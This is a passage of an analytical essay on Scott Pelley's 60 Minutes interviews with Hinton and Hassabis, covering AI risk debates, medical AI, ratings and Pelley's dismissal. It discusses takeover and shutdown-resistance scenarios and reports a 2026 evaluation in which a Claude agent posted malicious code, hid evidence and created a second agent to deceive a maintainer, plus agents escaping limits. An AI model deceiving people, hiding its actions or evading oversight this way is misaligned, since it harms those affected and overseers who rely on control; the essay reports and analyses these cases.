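Marcus objected that the two kinds of connection are too different to compare, since the brain has more than a thousand types of neuron and chatbots have nothing similar. Much of the brain also handles seeing, moving and keeping the body alive. Hinton also left out how much text a chatbot needs. A person reading 250 words a minute nonstop would take more than 4,000 years to read PaLM's training data. Chatbots may well store more facts per connection than people do, but people learn to speak and reason from a tiny fraction of the text.

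Pelley's best challenge was to Hinton's claim that nobody knows exactly what goes on inside a complicated network. "What do you mean we don't know exactly how it works?" Pelley asked. "It was designed by people." Hinton said it wasn't. People had designed the learning algorithm, which he compared to designing the principle of evolution, and the algorithm had then produced the network from data.

Pichai had answered a similar question in April by saying that nobody understands the human mind either. Hinton made the same comparison, but he also explained where the lack of understanding comes from, and Marcus agreed with him. The comparison with the brain goes too far because researchers can inspect every connection in an artificial network, change one and run the network again, which they cannot do with a person.

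### Escape and the off switch

The first danger Hinton described was that AI systems might escape control "by writing their own computer code to modify themselves", but he did not explain how this would work. A language model's abilities lie mostly in its connection strengths, which writing a program does not by itself change. To change them, the model would also need access to its own files or to the computers that train its successors. Marcus agreed that the danger was serious, and added that a system might also get out of control simply because it does not know what it is doing.

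Pelley asked why people could not turn off a malevolent system. Hinton said such systems would manipulate people, having learned from every novel ever written and "all the books by Machiavelli". Marcus called this "totally right" and argued that a program need not understand Machiavelli if it can repeat the right passages. But persuasion protects a system only if it has some reason to stay on and can communicate with whoever could turn it off.

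Events in 2026 made both worries more concrete. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped OpenAI's limits and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *'We're creating alien beings'*. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported a case of persuasion that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, described in a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's safety evaluation of Anthropic's Claude. A Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete its task, and a human maintainer stood in its way. The agent hid the evidence and created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable. The second agent's job was to deceive a person who was in the way, which is close to what Hinton had described to Pelley, although the maintainer was not trying to switch anything off. Neither case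 involved a system rewriting itself.

### "Why would they want to?"

When Pelley asked about the risks, Hinton first described a class of people who would be unemployed and "not valued much" because machines do their work. The narration added fake news, bias in hiring and policing, and battlefield robots. Hinton then said he saw no path that guaranteed safety. He said people normally get something wrong the first time they deal with it, but must not this time.

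Pelley asked why not. "Well, because they might take over," Hinton said. Pelley asked, "Why would they want to?" Hinton replied that he was not saying it would happen. He said it would be great to stop them from ever wanting to, but that it was not clear that anyone could.

Pelley did not press Hinton for a reason, but Hinton has given one elsewhere. He told Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, that the problem arises if a superintelligent system "saw us as an obstacle to getting what it wanted". On this account, the system needs only a goal that people might interfere with and the ability to stop them, even if it does not hate people or enjoy power. Such a goal could come from training, because developers reward a system for answers that people like. In the talk Field reported, Hinton said this "is not the same as ensuring that it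 is pursuing goals we intended".

LeCun rejects the idea that an intelligent machine must want power. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he said that the desire to dominate belongs to social species with hierarchies, and that orangutans are clever without having it. This does not answer Hinton, who does not claim that intelligence makes a machine ambitious. Hinton told the same audience in 2026 that being intelligent and "wanting what we want" are two very different things. He also separates intelligence from goals, but concludes that an intelligent machine need not want what is good for people.

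LeCun's other proposal does address Hinton's account. He would build fixed objectives into a system so that it could not produce any output that violated them, and he compared choosing these objectives to writing laws. The chatbots companies have released do not work this way, and the objectives could have loopholes, as laws do.

He also answered the claim that people get new things wrong the first time. He said that airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering, and that AI will too. TIME added an editor's note that thousands of passengers had died in the process. The aviation industry survived those crashes and learned from them, but Hinton worries about a failure that leaves nobody able to correct it.

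Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, feared most that exaggerated talk of extinction would produce rules that crush open-source AI. In late October 2023 he accused large technology companies of "lying" about some AI risks to bring in strict regulation and shut out competitors, VentureBeat reported. The charge may be true of some companies, but it hardly applies to Hinton, who had left Google so that he could speak about the risks. A company's motive for spreading a warning also doesn't show that the warning is false. Bengio sided with Hinton, telling Business Insider that there was "too much uncertainty" and that the stakes were too high.

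### Audience, press and repeat

The episode drew 9.68 million viewers, about 2.3 million more than the Google report. The program's audiences ranged from 6.4 to 11.8 million that autumn, so the increase may not reflect interest in Hinton. Fortune (2023) had reported in September that the program's stories combined drew another 15 million views a week on digital platforms.

Fortune's article on the interview, published two days after it aired, emphasized the remark about manipulating people. It also called unemployment Hinton's biggest worry, although on air he had only listed it first. CBS News' *The risks and promise of artificial intelligence* quoted him as recommending "quite a lot of awe" and "a little tiny bit of dread", a milder remark that the broadcast left out. Most readers who commented on Marcus's column were hostile, and one called the report "pure fear-mongering", but a sceptic's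 readers are not a fair sample of the public.

*60 Minutes* repeated the report on 16 June 2024 with small changes, such as to Hinton's age, but did not add a critic. CBS News titled the online clip *AI "might take over" one day if it isn't developed responsibly*. Hinton had not stated the condition about responsible development. He had told Pelley that he could see no path that guaranteed safety.

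### Hinton's claims in late 2026

Hinton named health care as the area where AI would do almost entirely good, and said AI was "already comparable with radiologists" at understanding medical images. Marcus wanted Pelley to bring up Hinton's 2016 remark that people should stop training radiologists. Marcus wrote that seven years later, machines had replaced no radiologists.

The best evidence on the claim came in January 2026, when Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet on a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI to help read mammograms detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent when two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. False alarms were no more common in the AI group. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

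The trial supports Hinton's optimism about health care, but it tested radiologists working with AI, not AI alone. Marcus said in 2023 that combining the two gave the best results. The trial also fits the assistant Pichai described to Pelley better than it fits Hinton's 2016 advice.

Hinton has since given differing estimates of the danger. In one, reported by Fortune, he put the chance that AI would take over at 10 to 20 percent and called this a "wild guess". In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that the figure was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. According to Constantin, Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing. This comparison is a good reason for caution if the figure is roughly right, but it does not explain where the figure comes from.

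A week later, the headline of Alpañés (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, quoted him as giving a 1 percent chance that AI "will destroy us". The two figures are consistent if he thinks people would usually survive a takeover. But in November, when Kennedy asked whether AI might exterminate mankind, he said there was "a significant chance of that". His numbers are better read as a sign of how worried he is than as estimates.

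Hinton's proposals have become more specific. In 2023 he asked for experiments, government regulation and a treaty banning military robots. Constantin reported that in October 2026 Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists who want a global organisation to write rules for containing AI models capable of hacking and to log every failure to contain one.

Hinton had told Pelley that he had no regrets, because of AI's potential for good. By November 2026 he was less sure that the good would outweigh the harm. Booth (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton*, reported that he thought people might turn out to have been better off never developing AI. He also warned that it could cause a large incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of financial or power systems.

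## The April 2025 interview with Demis Hassabis and Pelley's dismissal in 2026

Between Pelley's second and third AI reports, two people he had interviewed won Nobel Prizes. In October 2024, Hinton shared the physics prize with John Hopfield for early work on neural networks. A day later, Hassabis and his DeepMind colleague John Jumper shared half of the chemistry prize for predicting the structures of proteins. The other half went to David Baker, who designs new proteins. CBS posted a *60 Minutes* video on Hinton's and Hassabis's prizes on 13 October.

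Hassabis also had a bigger job by 2025. Four days after the April 2023 broadcast, Google had merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, and put him in charge of the combined group. He was now responsible for the models behind Gemini, the chatbot that had replaced Bard, so he had a product to defend. VentureBeat (2025) noted that the new interview followed a Google conference at which the company seemed to have overtaken OpenAI in selling powerful, affordable AI to businesses.

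Pelley's report aired on 20 April 2025. He introduced Hassabis as "a genius who may hold the cards of our future", according to the transcript in Lifeboat's *Artificial intelligence could end disease, lead to "radical abundance"* (2025). The other people he interviewed, Bibo Xu, Alex Lee and Giulia Vezzani, also worked for Google, so once again no outsider assessed the company's claims.

### Paintings, glasses and robots

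The main demonstration was of Project Astra, an assistant that takes in live video and sound and answers aloud. It greeted Pelley with "Hello, Scott. It's nice to see you again." 9to5Google's *Google DeepMind on what's next for Gemini, AGI, and AI self-awareness* explained that this internal version stored key details from earlier conversations and the last ten minutes of the current one. With that memory, Astra could greet Pelley this way without having any feelings about him.

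Pelley showed Astra artworks that *60 Minutes* had chosen. Astra identified the paintings, answered questions about them and made up a story about Edward Hopper's *Automat*, which shows a woman alone at a café table. CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* quotes the story, in which the woman is "perhaps named Eleanor" and feels melancholy about her unfulfilled dreams.

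60 Minutes sensibly chose the works itself, which made it harder for Google to rehearse. But *Automat* is famous, and critics have written about the woman's loneliness for decades. Astra could have recognised the painting and based its account of the mood on their descriptions. A photograph the crew had taken that morning would have been a better test of whether Astra could interpret an unfamiliar scene.

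The team also tried a version of Astra built into glasses, which recognised what the wearer was looking at and answered through a speaker. In another demonstration, a robot had to find a block of the colour made by mixing yellow and blue, so it first had to work out that the colour was green. Hassabis expected a "breakthrough moment" for useful robots within a couple of years.

CBS still suggested, to some extent, that machines teach themselves. Its companion article said that AI programs go out onto the internet for months to learn on their own and may return with unexpected skills. In fact, engineers collect the data and train the model on the company's computers. Hassabis gave a better explanation, saying that his researchers have theories about what a system will be able to do but do not program in what it learns from the data. He added that it learns "like a human being would", which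 is hard to reconcile with how much more text a language model needs than a child does.

### AGI by 2030 and self-awareness

Hassabis predicted AGI in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. When Pelley asked about 2030, Hassabis described a system that "really understands everything around you" and is part of everyday life. VentureBeat reported that AGI could arrive "as soon as 2030", which is accurate but gives only the early end of his range.

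He has since shortened the forecast. In June 2026 he told an audience at Stanford that people would look back and see they had been standing in "the foothills of the singularity", meaning the start of a period of runaway technological change. He also said that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026) reports that in August he called AGI "close at hand". By October he expected it within two to three years, in 2028 or 2029, according to The Free Press Journal.

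The April 2025 forecast cannot be proved wrong before 2035, and the revision shows only that Hassabis has become more confident. He also has a stake in the answer, though it changed in August 2026, when he stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, linked the reorganisation to delayed models and a series of departures. Hassabis said leaving daily management would let him concentrate on the wider development of AGI.

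Hassabis answered Pelley's questions about self-awareness more fully than Manyika had when asked about Bard in 2023. He said that no current system seemed self-aware or conscious to him, but that self-awareness was possible in theory. When Pelley asked whether it was a goal, Hassabis said "not explicitly," but that it might happen "implicitly" because a useful assistant has to understand the difference between itself and other people.

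He then said that people regard one another as conscious because they behave alike and are made of the same material. A machine could behave like a person but would not be made of the same material, so its saying the same things as a person would be weaker evidence that it felt the same things. The argument leaves open whether silicon can support consciousness, but it implies that talking to a chatbot will not settle whether the chatbot is conscious.

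Hassabis advised building intelligent tools first and using them to advance neuroscience before crossing "the threshold" of self-awareness. This is hard to reconcile with his previous answer, because if self-awareness can appear unintentionally, a company may cross that threshold before learning where it is.

### Imagination and the mathematics of 2026

Hassabis thought that AI still lacked imagination. He said one could think of the systems as "the average of all the human knowledge that's out there". They could not yet, he said, come up with a question, conjecture or hypothesis that nobody had thought of before, but he expected them to develop imagination eventually.

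Even in April 2025 this was a little too strong. Two months earlier, Google had announced an "AI co-scientist" designed to propose hypotheses. One of its hypotheses, about how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, matched a result that researchers at Imperial College London had not yet published. An earlier paper of theirs had come close to it, however.

Two mathematical results in late 2026 ended the comparison with an average. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had gone unproved since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional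 Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

These results do not settle whether AI can ask an important new question, because people had posed both problems. Bernhard Riemann noticed a possible pattern and saw that it would matter for the primes. Claude and Alpöge showed that he was right. The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October do not settle the question either. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

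Proving conjectures and posing them overlap somewhat. A long proof needs many intermediate statements, and whoever finds it must guess which are true and useful. Systems that can prove famous conjectures must therefore be able to propose smaller ones. No one has yet shown that they can judge, without being given a target, which new question would be worth years of work.

Hassabis has suggested testing this by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. But researchers would need to keep all later physics out of the training data, and the translations hidden in PaLM's data show how hard that is to verify.

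### The end of disease and "radical abundance"

Hassabis told Pelley that AI might one day help to "cure all disease", according to VentureBeat. CBS reported that he thought the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade.

Hassabis based this on DeepMind's success with proteins and the slowness of drug development. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so a predicted structure helps chemists choose molecules that might fit. He said that designing one drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might cut the time to "maybe months or maybe even weeks".

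The two figures measure different things. Ten years is roughly how long it takes to develop a drug, and tests in people usually take more than half of that time. Even if software designed a perfect molecule in a week, doctors would still have to wait two years to find out whether it was safe after two years of use.

About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, many because acting on the chosen protein does not help patients enough. Researchers cannot predict this from the protein's structure alone. AI might still raise the success rate by finding better proteins to target, which is a stronger reason for optimism than faster drug design. But even with a much higher success rate, some diseases would remain unexplained, some infections would evolve resistance, and some patients would be unable to get the drugs.

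Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet company that Hassabis founded in 2021 to design drugs with AI, illustrates the problem. In January 2025 he hoped to have its drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year, but a year later he expected the first trials by the end of 2026. A drug that entered its first trial then would normally reach patients in the 2030s, if it worked. For the forecast to come true, nearly every other disease would also need a successful treatment by 2035.

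Hassabis also told Pelley that AI could bring "radical abundance", which CBS explained as the elimination of scarcity. He used the phrase again in February 2026, when he told Fortune that a "new golden era of discovery" was coming. However, Lichtenberg (2026) reported that this era would follow a turbulent transition of about a decade. Cheap machine intelligence could lower the cost of anything that depends on expertise, but it would not create more land in cities or determine who receives the gains. CBS's article on the Hassabis broadcast does not include unemployment among the risks, although it was the first danger Hinton had listed for Pelley.

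### Misuse, control and competition

Hassabis named two main dangers. The first was that people would use AI to cause harm, which CBS noted was already happening with some systems. That February, he had asked in Axios (2025), "How do you stop bad actors repurposing general purpose technology for harmful ends?" The problem is greatest in the field he was most hopeful about, because a program that can predict which molecules will act on the body can help someone design a poison as well as a medicine. He told Axios that freely shared AI made the problem harder. A company can block a customer who misuses its chatbot, but it cannot take back a model's connection strengths once it has published them.

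The second danger was losing control of AI systems as they become more powerful and autonomous. Because an agent acts on its own, it may carry out a bad idea before anyone can read and reject it, as they could with a chatbot's advice.

Earlier in the report, viewers had heard that Google was training Gemini to book tickets and shop online, a modest form of the independence that worried Hassabis. He had told Axios that companies would build such agents anyway because they would be more useful, economically and scientifically. The obvious question for Pelley to ask was how much independence Google would give Gemini before Google knew how to keep control of it. The published accounts of the interview do not mention a question like this.

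Hassabis proposed controlling AI systems by giving them values and "guardrails", or built-in safety limits. He believed the systems could learn morality from demonstrations and teaching, "much in the way that you would teach a child". A guardrail, such as requiring a person's approval for every payment, is meant to work even if that training fails.

The comparison with a child makes the first job sound easier than it is. Parents can rely on traits children already have, such as attachment to other people and discomfort at their distress. Developers can only reward behaviour they observe, so a system that has learned to look good when checked may earn the same reward as one that has learned to be good. Hinton's warning that AI might take over is based largely on the difficulty of telling these two systems apart.

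Hassabis also worried about competition. VentureBeat quoted his fear that companies trying to lead the field would end up in "a race to the bottom for safety". Testing takes time, so a laboratory that tests thoroughly may lose customers to one that does not, and each has a reason to test less even if all of them would prefer to be careful. He therefore wanted the leading companies and countries to coordinate.

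Hassabis had been saying something similar since before ChatGPT. In November 2022 he told TIME that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", as Perrigo (2025) recalled in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. But Google was now one of the companies developing AI fastest. In February 2025 it had dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and Hassabis and Manyika, both of whom Pelley had interviewed, signed the announcement. Asking about that decision would have been a good way to test what Google was willing to give up for safety, but accounts of the broadcast don't mention any question about it.

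At Stanford in June 2026, Hassabis again warned of a race to the bottom and asked for "smart regulation" that could keep pace with the technology. That September he backed a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow AI development, according to Axios. This went further than anything in accounts of his interview with Pelley.

The 14-minute report seems to have spent about two minutes each on AI's risks and benefits. Most of the rest covered Hassabis himself and what AI could do. This rough estimate assumes the report had the same proportions as CBS's article on the broadcast, which condenses the interview. About 145 of the article's roughly 1,000 words concern dangers and safeguards, and about 140 concern proteins, medicine and abundance. CBS's headline for the transcript favoured the benefits, mentioning the end of disease and "radical abundance" but no danger.

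VentureBeat ended its account with Hassabis's hope that "new great philosophers" would come along to explain what such systems mean for humanity.

### Viewers and public opinion

The edition drew 6.33 million viewers on Easter Sunday, fewer than either of Pelley's earlier AI reports. The first 30 editions of that season averaged about 7.5 million, and the season's official average was 8.7 million, which includes people who watched up to 35 days later. The ratings cover the whole edition, which included reports on bird flu and monarch butterflies, so they do not show how many people tuned in for Hassabis.

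Americans became more worried about AI during these years. The Pew Research Center regularly asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said they were more concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, then stayed about level, at 51 percent in August 2024 and 50 percent in June 2025.

The timing does not fit well with the idea that Pelley caused the increase in concern. Nearly all of the increase came before the Hinton interview, the most alarming of the three, and concern did not rise afterward. The Google report aired during the increase, but there was also news in that period of ChatGPT's rapid spread, the open letter calling for a pause, Hinton's departure from Google and the statement on extinction.

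The effect of a broadcast this size would also be hard to detect in a national poll. The Hinton interview drew 9.68 million viewers, equivalent to less than 4 percent of American adults. If one in ten viewers had become newly concerned about AI, the national figure would have risen by less than half a percentage point, well within a normal poll's margin of error. No study appears to have linked opinion about AI to any of the three broadcasts. A researcher could test for an effect by showing the report to a random half of a group and then comparing the two halves' opinions about AI.

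### Pelley's dismissal

The conflict over CBS's independence that ended Pelley's career at the network became public a week after the Hassabis report. Bill Owens, the executive producer of *60 Minutes*, had resigned, saying he had lost the independence that honest journalism requires. On 27 April 2025 Pelley told viewers that Paramount, which owned CBS and needed government approval for a merger, had begun to supervise the program's content in new ways. He said Paramount had not blocked any stories.

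CBS fired Pelley on 2 June 2026. CBS News (2026) reported that he had a "tense and confrontational exchange" the day before with Nick Bilton, the program's new executive producer. KYMA's *CBS News fires '60 Minutes' correspondent Scott Pelley* (2026) reported that Pelley had accused Bari Weiss, the network's editor-in-chief, of "trying to kill 60 Minutes" at a staff meeting. He also told Bilton that he would never be welcome there. Bilton wrote in his letter that CBS was dismissing Pelley for cause and cited Pelley's "antipathy to the future of the show". Weiss said she wanted a newsroom built on trust and mutual respect.

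Pelley said the real problem was editorial interference. He accused the new leaders of telling him to put falsehoods and unverified statements into a political story, and said he had ignored the instructions. He later identified the story as a report on protests in Minnesota against Immigration and Customs Enforcement. According to Pelley, CBS wanted him to say that Renée Good was driving toward the officer who killed her, which he said video contradicted.

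The two accounts do not contradict each other, since CBS described how Pelley behaved at the meeting and Pelley described why he was angry. Neither side mentioned his AI reports, and nothing in the dispute suggests that the reports played a part.

Other *60 Minutes* correspondents also covered AI. In November 2024 Lesley Stahl reported on workers in Kenya who help train AI systems. The next month Anderson Cooper reported on the use of AI to harm minors' reputations and privacy, and spoke to a victim, a parent and a lawyer from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Pelley's three reports did not include anyone whom AI had harmed. In November 2025 Cooper interviewed Amodei about the dangers of the technology Anthropic was building.
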